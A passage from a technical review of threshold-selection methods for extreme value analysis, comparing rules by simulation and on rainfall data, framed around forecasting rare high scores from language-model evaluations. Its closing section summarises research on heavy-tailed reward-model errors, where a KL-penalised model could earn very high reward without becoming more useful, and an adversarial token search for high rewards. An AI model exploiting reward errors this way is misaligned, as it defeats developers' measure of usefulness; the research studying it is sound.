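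The random choice of k also invalidates the usual confidence interval. The estimation error has heavier tails than a normal distribution, and a 95% interval that treats the chosen k as fixed excludes the true exponent more than 8% of the time instead of 5%. Drees and colleagues derive a correct interval for exact power laws, which is about 40% wider when the rule uses all the scores.

Belzile and Davison's summary of this work, that the rule sets thresholds too high, is accurate when the distribution changes abruptly at some level. In one simulation with 2,000 scores, where a power law held only for the top half, the RMSE was 31% above the minimum, mainly because k was often too small. When the transition is smooth, Drees and colleagues found that the rule usually sets the threshold too low because it detects the change too late. In networks they simulated to resemble Facebook wall posts,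 the average k was 1,857 and the best k was 523. Most real tails emerge gradually, so an evaluator should be prepared for either error.

Similar rules exist for the GPD. Pickands suggested in 1975 minimising the distance between the observed excesses and the fitted GPD. Silva Lomba and Fraga Alves use L-moments instead, in a rule with these steps:

1. Take 10 or 20 candidate thresholds, starting at the 25th percentile.
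2. For the excesses over each one, calculate the L-skewness τ₃ and the L-kurtosis τ₄. These are the third and fourth L-moments divided by the second, and they measure asymmetry and the weight of the tails.
3. Choose the threshold at which the point (τ₃, τ₄) lies closest to the curve τ₄ = τ₃(1 + 5τ₃)/(5 + τ₃), which every GPD with ξ below 1 satisfies.

For example, an exponential tail has τ₃ = 1/3 and τ₄ = 1/6. The calculation is almost instant, but the rule can choose only from its set of candidate thresholds. With 2,000 scores, it can choose a threshold with 1,500 exceedances, but the 10-candidate version cannot choose one with fewer than 150. The distance also does not account for noise, so if the GPD holds at every candidate, the choice among them is down to chance. Silva Lomba and Fraga Alves describe the procedure as fundamentally heuristic.

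### Sequential goodness-of-fit tests

Another group of rules looks for the lowest threshold that passes a test of fit. The simplest version starts at the bottom and stops at the first threshold where the test doesn't reject the GPD. This often stops too early, because a weak test can pass a bad threshold by chance. Bader, Yan and Zhang (2016), in *Automated Threshold Selection for Extreme Value Analysis via Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, use all the test results together:

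1. Fix a grid of thresholds and fit the GPD to the excesses over each by maximum likelihood.
2. Calculate the Anderson-Darling statistic for each fit. It measures the gap between the fitted and observed distributions, with extra weight at both ends.
3. Convert each statistic to a p-value, the probability of a fit at least this bad if the excesses do follow a GPD.
4. For each j, average −log(1 − p) over the j lowest thresholds.
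5. Find the largest j for which the average is at most α, for example 0.05. Reject those j thresholds and use the next one up.

Steps 4 and 5 are a stopping rule called ForwardStop, by G'Sell and colleagues. Suppose six thresholds give these p-values:

| Threshold | p-value | Average of −log(1 − p) so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.047 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.038 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.036 |
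| 5 | 0.30 | 0.100 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.199 |

The simple version would stop at the second threshold, where p is above 0.05. ForwardStop rejects the first four and selects the fifth. StrongStop, a stricter alternative by the same group, limits the probability of rejecting any good threshold. It rejects only the first threshold here and selects the second. A rule that guards more strictly against rejecting good thresholds is more likely to accept bad ones, which is the more serious error if low scores distort the forecast.

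G'Sell and colleagues proved that ForwardStop controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of rejected thresholds that were good. The proof assumes independent tests, so it doesn't cover this use, where tests at neighbouring thresholds share most of their scores. A few odd scores near the top can produce a run of low p-values, which the average in step 4 treats as separate evidence. Bader and colleagues acknowledge the problem and rely on simulation to check the error rate. Belzile and Davison judge that the distortion seems small.

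The guarantee would also be less useful than it sounds even if the tests were independent. Suppose the ten lowest thresholds are deep in the bulk, with p-values near zero, and the eleventh has a p-value of 0.40. The average is 0.046, so ForwardStop rejects the eleventh threshold too, although the fit there is adequate. If the grid had left out the ten lowest thresholds, ForwardStop would have kept the eleventh. The selected threshold therefore depends on the choice of grid as well as on α.

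The p-values also cover only shapes between −0.5 and 1. Bader and colleagues simulated two million samples for each of a series of shapes in that range and interpolate between the results. Estimates outside that range, such as some of Zhou's for toxicity probabilities, need a slower simulation that can't produce very small p-values. Rounded scores, such as whole marks from a judge, need an adjustment because the usual p-values assume continuous data.

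Other sequential rules test for stability instead of fit. Northrop and Coleman (2014) divide the range above each threshold into intervals and test whether they all have the same ξ. Thompson and colleagues (2009) examine changes in the modified scale between successive thresholds. If the GPD holds, these changes should follow a normal distribution with mean zero, and they check this with Pearson's test at the 20% level. Both rules reuse the same scores across thresholds, so they have the same dependence problem.

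### Quantile distances averaged over bootstrap samples

A quantile-quantile plot shows misfit in the units of the score, which is closer to what a forecast needs than a gap in probability. Murphy, Tawn and Varty (2025) turned the plot into a rule, which Belzile and Davison describe as follows:

1. Fix a grid of thresholds and a set of probabilities between 0 and 1.
2. For each threshold, resample the exceedances many times and fit a GPD to each resample.
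3. At each of the fixed probabilities, compare the quantile of the fitted GPD with the observed quantile.
4. Average the absolute differences over all probabilities and all resamples, and choose the threshold with the smallest average.

The resampling penalises high thresholds because, with few exceedances, the refitted curves vary widely, which raises the average distance even if the GPD holds exactly. This addresses the main weakness of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov rule, which measures how well one fitted curve matches the data but not how much that curve could have varied.

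The user chooses the grid, the probabilities, the number of resamples and the measure of distance. An earlier version by Varty and colleagues (2021) measured distance after transforming the excesses to an exponential scale, which reduces the influence of the largest scores and leads to lower thresholds. Measuring on the original scale gives more accurate quantiles when ξ is positive. The method is slow, since 20 thresholds with 200 resamples each require 4,000 fits.

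Its main defect is that most of its comparisons are just above the threshold. With 400 exceedances and evenly spaced probabilities, 95% of the comparisons involve the lowest 380 exceedances. A low threshold can rate well if the fitted tail matches those closely, even if it misses the 20 highest scores, which matter most for extrapolation.

To correct this, Collings and colleagues (2025) propose TAILS, a version that discards all probabilities below a cutoff p₀ and gives more weight to the high ones. Belzile and Davison report that it selects much higher thresholds. However, the user has to set p₀, which means deciding in advance which part of the tail matters. Raising p₀ also leaves fewer and noisier quantiles for choosing the threshold.

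### Averaging over thresholds

The rules above all return a single threshold, and the usual confidence interval then treats it as known. Northrop, Attalides and Jonathan, whose account of the trade-off between bias and variance appeared earlier, avoid this by averaging over thresholds. They judge each candidate by how well it predicts scores above a common higher level v, called the validation threshold:

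1. For each candidate u, use Bayesian methods to find which values of σ, ξ and the proportion of scores above u are plausible.
2. Leave out one score at a time and calculate its predicted density at level v from the others. For a score below v, this is the predicted probability of being below v. For a score above v, it is the probability of exceeding v times the GPD density of the excess.
3. Add up the logarithms of these densities to get T(u).
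4. Choose the u with the largest T(u), or keep every candidate and weight it in proportion to e^T(u).

Using the same level v for every candidate threshold makes their totals comparable. Without it, the total for a low threshold would cover more scores than the total for a high one.

Suppose three candidate thresholds have T values of −412.0, −411.2 and −413.5, which give them weights of 0.29, 0.65 and 0.06. Using each in turn, we estimate the probability that a million deployment scores will include one above some dangerous level, and get 2%, 5% and 20%. The weighted average is 5.1%, and the third threshold contributes a quarter of it despite having only 6% of the weight. An evaluator who kept only the best threshold would report almost the same risk, 5%, but would miss that a plausible alternative gives a risk four times as high.

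The tuning constants are v, the grid and the parameter priors. Setting v is hard because it must be at least as high as every candidate threshold. With 2,000 scores and v at the 99th percentile, only 20 scores are available to test how well each candidate predicts the size of high scores. Belzile and Davison confirm earlier findings that the single best threshold varies greatly from sample to sample, which supports averaging. They also object that the likelihood behind T(u) is not a valid joint distribution for all the scores above the lowest threshold, which seems to affect the comparisons.

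Averaging can account for uncertainty only among the candidate thresholds. If all of them include too much of the bulk, every forecast is biased in the same direction, and so is their average. The weights also depend entirely on how well each candidate predicts scores within the sample, so they don't measure how accurate the forecasts are at the one-in-a-million level.

Splicing models also include this uncertainty. They join a curve for the bulk of the scores to a GPD for the tail and estimate the joining point u as a parameter, with its own margin of error. But the fit then depends on the thousands of scores in the bulk, so a curve that fits them badly can move the threshold and distort the tail. Belzile and Davison add that the likelihood for u often has several peaks or is nearly flat.

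### Fixed rules

A fixed rule sets k from the sample size alone. Bader and colleagues mention two common ones, the top 10% of the scores and the top √n. A more recent rule comes from importance sampling, which estimates averages under one distribution using weighted draws from another. The estimate is unreliable if a few weights are enormous. Pareto-smoothed importance sampling fits a GPD to the largest weights and replaces them with smoother values from the fitted curve. Statistical software does this thousands of times without supervision, so it needs a threshold rule that never fails.

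For S draws, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, use the largest

min(S/5, 3√S)

weights. The two terms are equal at S = 225. With 4,000 draws the rule uses about 190 weights, and with 2,000 about 134. *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same rule, rounded down to a whole number. Vehtari and colleagues also tried several quick data-driven rules, including Pickands' minimum distance, and found them so noisy that they greatly increased the variance of the estimated shape. They chose the multiplier 3 by simulation.

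The method also has a cut-off for ξ, above which the software warns that the results are unreliable. Vehtari and colleagues originally set it at 0.7. According to the release note *New sample size specific diagnostic threshold for Pareto k*, a 2022 revision changed it to the smaller of 0.7 and 1 − 1/log₁₀(S), where S is the number of draws. This gives 0.5 for 100 draws, 0.67 for 1,000, and 0.7 above about 2,200. Stan's *loo glossary* notes that the software uses the nominal number of draws, which makes the cut-off slightly too high when the draws are correlated. The cut-off concerns whether an average of the weights is reliable and is not a test of the threshold, so an evaluator forecasting the highest risk score has no reason to discard a fit because ξ is above 0.7.

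A rule that always uses the same fraction of the scores is inconsistent, meaning that its estimate doesn't approach the true ξ as n grows. The threshold stays at the same percentile, so the noise shrinks but the bias doesn't. With ρ = −1/2 and β = 1, the Hill estimate from the top 10% is on average 21% too high, whether n is 2,000 or two million. The 3√S rule avoids this because the share of draws it uses shrinks as S grows. Belzile and Davison also recommend a shrinking share, but the share grows in their printed example, which takes the n − n^q largest scores with q = 0.995 or 0.999. At q = 0.995 this is 3.7% of 2,000 scores and 6.7% of a million.

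Inconsistency matters much less at a single, moderate sample size. The next table gives the RMSE of Hill's estimator, in multiples of ξ, for 2,000 scores with β = 1, calculated from the earlier error formula.

| Rule | k | ρ = −1 | ρ = −1/2 | ρ = −1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 200 | 0.087 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 3√n | 134 | 0.093 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| √n | 44 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Best k for each ρ | 200, 67, 27 | 0.087 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

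The 3√n rule is within 25% of the best possible error in all three cases, even though its k is up to five times too large. The error changes slowly near its minimum, so a roughly suitable k is nearly as good as the best one. A data-driven rule helps only if its choice of k removes more noise than it adds, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov rule adds 37% to the RMSE for an exact power law. Vehtari and colleagues report that most of their results were insensitive to the number of weights. Their earlier rule of S/5, which used 800 of 4,000 draws instead of 190, also performed well.

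A fixed rule also prevents an evaluator from trying several thresholds and reporting the most convenient forecast. But it can't adapt to the scores. If only 2% of the prompts are adversarial and only they produce very high scores, at least four fifths of the top 10% will be ordinary prompts, and the rule won't reveal this.

### Models that need no exact threshold

Belzile and Davison ask at the end of their review whether searching for a threshold is misguided, since a gradual transition from bulk to tail leaves no correct threshold. This objection applies most to rules based on tests, because they are designed to find the lowest threshold above which the GPD holds, and it may not hold exactly above any threshold. With rules that minimise an error or a distance, the threshold only has to be a useful compromise, but it depends on which error or distance is minimised.

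Extended GPD models respond by describing the transition as well as the tail. The evaluator sets a low threshold and adds a parameter κ that changes the shape of the distribution near it. If G(y) is the GPD's probability of an excess of at most y, the simplest extended model, by Papastathopoulos and Tawn (2013), replaces it with

G(y)^κ

When κ is 1, this is the ordinary GPD. For large y, the probability of exceeding y is close to κ·(1 − G(y)), so the tail still has shape ξ. An evaluator can keep κ in the model, or raise the threshold until the interval for κ includes 1 and then use the ordinary GPD.

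At the threshold, this model's density is zero if κ is above 1 and infinite if κ is below 1. Gamet and Jalbert (2022) proposed versions without this problem. Huet, Naveau and Sabourin (2026) use an extended model to choose a threshold for the ordinary GPD. They fit it to a large share of the scores and set the threshold at the highest point where the density curve changes from bending downwards to bending upwards, because the GPD density always bends upwards when ξ is above −1/2. Belzile and Davison found that the result can depend heavily on where the initial fit starts.

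The extra parameter makes the other estimates less precise, because κ, σ and ξ can partly compensate for one another. For an exponential tail with κ = 1, adding κ to the model raises the standard error of ξ by 23% and of σ by 59% for the same number of exceedances. The extended model therefore needs about 150 exceedances to estimate ξ as precisely as the ordinary GPD does with 100. With 2,000 scores, this means lowering the threshold from the 95th percentile to about the 92nd, which seems a small drawback if the model describes the transition well.

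But a single κ can describe only some transitions. If κ is 2, the probability of exceeding y differs from 2·(1 − G(y)) by 5% where 1 − G(y) is 0.1, and by 0.5% where it is 0.01. The correction fades quickly, so above a high threshold the model is nearly an ordinary GPD with a constant shape. It can correct a mismatch just above the threshold, but not the slow drift in shape that continues far into the tail of normally distributed scores. Belzile and Davison also observe that uncertainty grows less for distant levels than for the parameters, and they leave open whether the extra uncertainty is worthwhile.

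## Comparing the rules: simulations with a known tail, and one real record

In simulations with about 2,000 scores, no automatic rule for choosing the threshold was best for every kind of tail, and most rules were about equally good at moderate extrapolation. On a real rainfall record, switching between maximum likelihood and the Hill estimator changed the forecast far more than switching between rules did. Neither comparison extrapolates nearly as far as a one-in-a-million forecast, where the threshold matters more.

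### Eighteen procedures on simulated scores

Belzile and Davison drew samples of 2,000 values from 16 distributions with limiting shapes between −0.25 and 1. They ran 18 procedures that fit the GPD by maximum likelihood and gave each the same candidate thresholds, one at every percentile from the 80th to the 98th. Each procedure estimated the level that one value in 1,000 exceeds.

They compared each procedure with an oracle, which uses the true level to pick the candidate threshold with the closest estimate. The next table gives the median error of the best and worst procedures as a multiple of the oracle's error, for seven of the distributions.

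| Distribution | Limiting ξ | Best procedure | Worst procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPD | −0.15 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Exponential | 0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Lognormal | 0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPD | 0.15 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| GPD whose shape changes at the 90th percentile | 0.25 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Fréchet | 0.5 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Cauchy (positive half) | 1 | 2.9 | 4.8 |

The oracle can benefit from luck in a particular sample, so a real rule is unlikely to reach 1. For exponential scores, the worst procedure's error was only a quarter larger than the best one's. The gap was wider for heavy tails, but no procedure was best in every case.

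Many procedures chose the 80th percentile, the lowest threshold available, more often than any other. The oracle usually chose a threshold between the 87th and 90th percentiles. This is weak evidence for that range, because it is in the middle of the grid and random choices would also average there.

Several procedures did well relative to the oracle, including the rule that averages quantile distances over bootstrap samples. Its variant TAILS, which sets higher thresholds, did better for heavy tails. The method of Northrop and colleagues, which averages over thresholds, was competitive for every distribution. Its weights were nearly uniform, apart from lower weights on the highest thresholds, so most of the benefit may come from the averaging rather than the weighting.

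Wadsworth's 2016 test, which checks for a change in the differences between successive estimates of ξ, was competitive when it worked but failed in a third of samples. ForwardStop lowered thresholds that were usually low already, so Belzile and Davison advise against it.

They also varied the sample size between 1,000 and 4,000 values. Most procedures changed their chosen percentile by only 1% or 2%, so they behaved much like rules that use a fixed percentage of the data. Correlation between successive values led to large overestimates of the target level. Rounding had little effect on most rules, but it did affect the goodness-of-fit rule of Bader and colleagues, whose p-values rely on the data being continuous. The frequency with which that rule chose the 80th percentile changed by around 57% on average.

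### Why the threshold mattered so little

A low threshold normally biases the estimate, but the bias was small for the one-in-1,000 level. Belzile and Davison fitted the GPD to a million exceedances of the 80th percentile for each of 11 distributions that are not exact GPDs. For nine of them, the fitted level was within 4% of the truth. The largest error was 11%, for a very heavy tail with a logarithmic factor.

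Raising the threshold also has little effect on the noise. For 2,000 exponential scores, the large-sample variances from the section on maximum likelihood give these standard errors, as percentages of the true level:

| Threshold at the | Exceedances k | One score in 1,000 | One score in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80th percentile | 400 | 7.4% | 23% |
| 90th percentile | 200 | 7.8% | 29% |
| 98th percentile | 40 | 8.0% | 46% |

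For the score exceeded one time in 1,000, a higher threshold makes the parameters noisier but shortens the extrapolation, and the two effects nearly cancel. This target needs very little extrapolation because about two of 2,000 scores should exceed it, and the average of the second and third highest would estimate it with a standard error of about 10%. For the score exceeded one time in a million, raising the threshold until 40 scores exceed it instead of 400 doubles the error. A rule that did well in these simulations could therefore do badly at the rarer levels an evaluator cares about.

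Maximum likelihood did worse when ξ was 0.5 or more. For an exact GPD with 400 exceedances, the standard error of the one-in-1,000 score's excess over the 80th percentile is about 10% at ξ = 0, 24% at ξ = 0.5 and 39% at ξ = 1. Belzile and Davison say such heavy tails are rare in applications, but Zhou's estimates for toxicity probabilities above the 95th percentile were well over 0.5.

The simulated distributions are also mostly smooth, with a single source of scores. An evaluation that mixes ordinary and adversarial prompts may be closer to the distribution whose shape changes from −0.5 to 0.25 at the 90th percentile. On that distribution, every procedure's error was at least 3.5 times the oracle's, compared with 1.9 to 2.5 times for an exact GPD with ξ = 0.15.

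### Rules built on the Hill estimator

A second set of simulations covered 21 rules that can choose almost any k, most of which use the Hill estimator and Weissman's formula. Belzile and Davison found that the Hill estimator did poorly when ξ was small and very well for very heavy tails, roughly the reverse of maximum likelihood. Its estimates of the one-in-1,000 level were still more or less adequate for tails such as the lognormal, which look heavy at finite thresholds.

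The best rule again depended on the tail and on the measure of error. Guillou and Hall's stopping rule had the lowest bias. For ξ below 0.25, a 2019 rule by Danielsson and colleagues, which minimises the largest gap between fitted and observed quantiles, had the lowest mean squared error. For ξ of 0.5 or more, the lowest mean squared error came from a rule by Bladt, Albrecher and Beirlant that uses trimmed Hill estimators to choose k. SAMSEE also worked well for heavy tails.

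Rules that choose a very small k generally gave forecasts that varied too much from sample to sample. One exception, a rule by Dupuis and Victoria-Feser, used very few scores and underestimated ξ, but gave the best forecasts when ξ was small. Two rules kept too many scores, more than 15%, and tended to overestimate the target when ξ was small. The median estimate from one of them was about three times the true level.

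Two rules that minimise an estimate of the Hill estimator's mean squared error had low average errors for every distribution, but could be extremely inaccurate on a particular sample. An evaluator has only one sample, so this risk matters more than a slightly higher average error. Drees and Kaufmann's rule returned no valid k in around 80% of cases, but an evaluator can at least see that failure.

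Limiting the search helped most rules. When any of the 2,000 values could be the threshold, many rules set it deep in the bulk, and k varied much more. Restricting k to between 20 and 1,000 generally reduced the variance of the forecasts, although it biased the estimate of ξ for tails with ξ above 0.5.

### Longer extrapolations

In *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes*, Murphy, Tawn and Varty (2023) tested their quantile-distance rule farther into the tail. They compared it with Wadsworth's test and with the single best threshold from the method of Northrop and colleagues, using 500 samples of each distribution. For a sample of size n, they estimated the levels that one value in n, one in 10n and one in 100n exceeds.

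In three of their four main cases, the GPD holds exactly above 1, and the density jumps at that point. The quantile-distance rule located the jump with an RMSE of about 0.05 to 0.06, compared with 0.22 to 0.54 for the other two rules. Such jumps are rare in real data and make the threshold easier to find.

The other case, with a smooth transition, and a separate test on normal scores are more informative. Dividing the errors by the true levels gives these relative RMSEs:

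| Scores | Level that one value exceeds in | Quantile distance | Wadsworth | Northrop, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth transition, n = 1,000 | 1,000 | 12% | 14% | 14% |
| | 10,000 | 19% | 25% | 27% |
| | 100,000 | 26% | 38% | 48% |
| Normal, n = 2,000 | 2,000 | 6.5% | 7.3% | 6.8% |
| | 20,000 | 11% | 14% | 12% |
| | 200,000 | 16% | 20% | 17% |

The rules are nearly tied at one in n, as in the other study, and the gaps widen further out.

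In the smooth case, the GPD is exact only above 1, but the quantile-distance rule chose thresholds averaging about 0.49. It still gave the best forecasts, because the extra exceedances reduced noise more than they increased bias. The bias is dangerous, however, because it makes the forecasts too low, by about 12% on average at one in 100,000.

In both studies, the quantile-distance rule forecast well, the single best threshold from Northrop's method varied greatly between samples, and Wadsworth's test often failed. In Murphy and colleagues' simulations, the test returned no threshold for 26% of the samples with 480 values, and it failed systematically when ξ was below −0.05.

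The two studies differ on how good the quantile-distance rule is. In Murphy and colleagues' four main cases, it beat both competitors at every target, though Northrop's method did slightly better in their samples of 20,000 values from a normal distribution. Belzile and Davison, who had no rule of their own in the comparison, found it one of several good choices. They also included averaging over thresholds, which Murphy and colleagues left out.

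Murphy and colleagues' rule is stable when the grid of candidate thresholds changes, an advantage that doesn't depend on the choice of competitors. They tried seven grids on 154 flood peaks from the River Nidd in England. Their rule always chose either the lowest value, 65.1 cubic metres per second, or the 3rd percentile, 67.1. Northrop's method chose thresholds ranging from the lowest value to the 80th percentile.

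### Intervals that include the choice of threshold

A confidence interval that treats the chosen threshold as known is too narrow. Murphy and colleagues correct this with a double bootstrap:

1. Resample all n scores with replacement, 200 times.
2. Run the threshold rule again on each resample and fit a GPD above the threshold it chooses.
3. Simulate 200 new sets of exceedances from each fitted GPD, refit, and calculate the target level.
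4. Take the interval from the resulting 40,000 levels.

They checked how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true level at the greatest distance, one in 100n:

| Scores | Threshold treated as known | Double bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth transition, n = 1,000 | 79% | 94% |
| Normal, n = 2,000 | 51% | 76% |

The double-bootstrap intervals were 62% wider on average in the first case and 67% wider in the second. For normal scores, they still missed the true level about a quarter of the time. Murphy and colleagues suggest that no threshold is high enough to remove the bias at realistic sample sizes. GPD fits to normal scores imply an upper limit that doesn't exist, so most of the misses are probably forecasts that are too low.

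Steps 1 to 4 work with almost any automatic threshold rule, and they seem worth doing whichever rule an evaluator chooses. The drawback is computing time, because the rule has to run 200 times.

### Is it better just to count?

A more basic objection is that extreme value methods may need more data than they save. In *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions*, a Winter Simulation Conference paper, Ahn, Juneja and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability p that a score exceeds a fixed level. They ask how many independent samples each method needs to get within 10% of p with 95% confidence.

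The naive method counts the samples above the level and divides by n. It assumes nothing about the distribution but needs roughly 480/p samples, or 480 million when p is one in a million.

Estimating p takes far fewer samples when the distribution's family is known. For an exact power law with a known starting point, the estimate of log p is the true value multiplied by ξ/ξ̂. When p is one in a million, log p is −13.8, so a 1% error in ξ changes p by about 14%. Estimating p to within 10% therefore requires estimating ξ to within about 0.7%. Hill's formula achieves this with roughly 75,000 samples, and Ahn and colleagues prove that about 150,000 are enough. The required number of samples grows in proportion to (log(1/p)/δ)², where δ is the permitted relative error in p.

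The saving largely disappears for the GPD. Ahn and colleagues estimate ξ with the adaptive Hill estimator of Boucheron and Thomas and take the scale from a robust version of the mean. For GPD scores that start at zero, the Hill estimator has a bias with ρ = −ξ, as shown in the section on that estimator, so its error shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. This raises the exponent on log(1/p)/δ in their bound from 2 to (1 + 2ξ)/ξ, which is 4 when ξ is 0.5 and 6 when ξ is 0.25. When p is one in a million, log(1/p)/δ is 138. Ignoring the unknown constants in the bounds, the required sample size therefore rises from about 19,000 (138²) to about 360 million (138⁴) when ξ is 0.5, similar to what counting needs.

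Their experiments support the same conclusion. For GPD scores with ξ = 0.5, the naive method needed fewer samples for probabilities down to about one in a million. A second experiment used a density proportional to (log(1 + x)/(1 + x))³, which approaches a power law very slowly. Even with more than a billion samples, the extreme value estimate of a one-in-a-million probability was off by more than 10% at every threshold they tried. They conclude that naive methods may be better than extreme value methods for probabilities as low as one in a million.

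The comparison applies to someone who can draw hundreds of millions of samples and wants 10% accuracy. It gives an evaluator with 2,000 scores no reason to count instead, because the count above a one-in-a-million level would be zero in 99.8% of evaluations.

The result also depends on the estimator. If every score follows a GPD with ξ = 0.5, the large-sample variance of maximum likelihood implies that it needs about 430,000 samples for the same accuracy, roughly a thousandth of the number needed for counting. Ahn and colleagues did not test maximum likelihood. Their results cover independent scores with positive ξ, so they don't apply to exponential or bounded tails, which logits may have. The theorem for the GPD also requires ξ below 0.5, which puts their experiment just outside its range.

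The warning about accuracy still holds with a better estimator. Suppose only the top 5% of scores follow a GPD with ξ = 0.5, and the evaluator wants to estimate a one-in-a-million probability to within a factor of two. This takes about 100,000 prompts with maximum likelihood, compared with about ten million with counting. With 2,000 prompts, one standard error of the maximum likelihood estimate is a factor of about 12.

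The choice of distribution family can matter even more. In an example from Ahn and colleagues, where the data have mean 10 and variance 2, the probability of exceeding 16.3 is 4.2 in a million under a normal fit and about 1,000 times higher under a GPD fit.

### Rainfall in Padova

Belzile and Davison also ran most of the rules on a real record of 3,311 daily rainfall totals above 2 mm in Padova, from July to September of each year between 1878 and 2016. They aimed to estimate the 100-year level, which a summer's highest total has a 1% chance of exceeding. There are about 24 such totals per summer, so roughly one in 2,400 exceeds that level.

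| | Likelihood-based rules | Hill-based and similar rules |
|---|---|---|
| Exceedances k | 34 to 663 | 1 to 665 |
| Shape ξ | 0.07 to 0.24 | 0.20 to 0.51 |
| 100-year level | 108 to 125 mm | 48 to 348 mm |

The likelihood-based rules give widely different thresholds, but their 100-year levels differ by only 15%. The other 21 rules differ widely in both. In Belzile and Davison's tables, 14 of these 21 give a level above the highest likelihood-based one, although Belzile and Davison write that the Hill-based rules mostly give lower levels.

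To separate the effect of the estimator from that of the rule, one can compare rules that happened to choose similar thresholds:

| Threshold | Maximum likelihood: ξ | 100-year level | Hill: ξ | 100-year level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 mm | 0.08 | 110 mm | 0.51 | 348 mm |
| 22 to 24 mm | 0.12 | 115 mm | 0.37 | 180 mm |
| 37 to 38 mm | 0.24 | 125 mm | 0.30 | 136 mm |
| 48 to 53 mm | 0.09 | 117 mm | 0.31 | 140 mm |

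At the 16 mm threshold, switching from maximum likelihood to Hill's method triples the forecast. The maximum likelihood scale is about 12 mm. Hill's method fixes the scale at ξ times the threshold, so a shape of 0.08 would imply a scale of 1.3 mm, far too small for the many totals between 20 and 40 mm. Fitting those totals raises the Hill estimate of the shape to 0.51, which is also used for the extrapolation. At higher thresholds the excesses are smaller relative to the threshold, so the two methods agree more closely.

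No one knows the true 100-year level, but the record can still rule out some answers. From the published estimates, one can calculate how many days each fit above 16 mm predicts beyond higher levels:

| Days above | Record | Maximum likelihood | Hill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.8 mm | 131 | 138 | 126 |
| 48.0 mm | 45 | 51 | 64 |
| 76.4 mm | 10 | 9 | 26 |
| 117.6 mm | 1 | 1 | 11 |

The Hill fit matches the lower totals but predicts far too many very wet days, so the 348 mm forecast is not credible. The lowest forecast, 48 mm, is even less plausible, because the record has about 45 days above that level in 139 summers. It comes from a rule by Beirlant, Vynckier and Teugels that uses a different estimator of ξ. At a threshold of 13.5 mm, the rule gives ξ = 0.21, and Weissman's formula then sets the scale at only 2.8 mm. A shape estimate that works in one extrapolation formula can give a badly wrong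 forecast in another.

Hill's estimator gives more reasonable results when the rule sets a high threshold. The ten rules that kept between 28 and 138 totals, at most about 4% of the record, gave levels between 118 and 147 mm. Restricting k in advance would have avoided the worst forecasts here, as it did in the simulations.

Disagreement about k on this scale also occurs outside rainfall data. Belzile and Davison compared rules on 2,167 Danish fire insurance losses, a data set close in size to the opening example. Likelihood-based rules kept between 22 and 434 losses, and Hill-based and similar rules kept between 17 and 1,796.

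The likelihood-based rules agree closely in Padova partly because the extrapolation is short. The record should contain one or two totals above the 100-year level, so any fit that follows the highest totals will give a similar answer. The two fits above 16 mm and 38 mm differ by only 13% at that level. But for the level exceeded by one total in a million, the fit above 16 mm gives about 260 mm and the fit above 38 mm gives about 570 mm, and 139 summers of rain are too few to show which is closer.

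## Tail shape measured on language-model scores

In studies of tail shape, reward-model ratings and toxicity scores looked light-tailed on an unbounded scale, and response lengths looked heavy-tailed. None of these studies reliably showed that two language models differ in tail shape, which takes more data than most evaluations have. Detecting a difference of 0.10 in ξ takes about 1,570 exceedances per model, or 31,400 prompts with the threshold at the 95th percentile.

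### Hill plots of reward-model ratings

Developers often train a language model to produce completions that a reward model rates highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They measure this distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the trained and original models give every completion the same probability. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, because a model can then earn a very high reward without becoming more useful.

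The proof raises the probability of a reward above some very high level t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average reward. When c is 10 and t is a million, the KL divergence from this change is only about 0.0003 if the original probability of exceeding t was t^(−3), a power law, but about 10 if it was e^(−t), an exponential tail.

Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of reward scores from two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens and 16,000 shorter completions by Llama 7B-chat. On random tokens, Starling's rewards had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and the Hill plot seemed to settle near 0.20 over part of its range. On Llama's completions, the rewards were close to normal and the Hill plot never levelled off. They concluded that the rewards were consistent with light tails, though they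 called Starling's result on random tokens ambiguous.

The Hill plots add little to this conclusion. Exponential scores can also give a Hill estimate near 0.20, and the estimate depends on the reward's arbitrary zero point. A plot that never levels off doesn't rule out a power law either, because slow convergence can have the same effect. The comparison with an exponential distribution is better evidence, because the quantile plot for Llama's completions bends as expected for a lighter tail.

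Random samples can miss high rewards that training might reach, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for them with an algorithm that changes tokens to raise the reward. The best sequence it found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35, and doing so would raise the average reward by only about 0.026. They note that a stronger search might still reveal a heavy tail, and that a light-tailed reward suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

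Their definition of a heavy tail is also broader than a positive ξ. It includes any tail that eventually falls more slowly than every exponential, such as the lognormal's, whose limiting ξ is zero. For example, if the probability of exceeding x is e^(−x^0.8), the tail is heavy by this definition, but its penultimate shape at the 99th percentile is only 0.05. The standard error with 300 exceedances is 0.06, so an estimate near zero cannot establish that the KL penalty is safe.

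### Later work on reward tails

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, later proved that whether optimising a measure harms the true goal depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the two. An evaluator who has only the measured reward cannot observe this gap.

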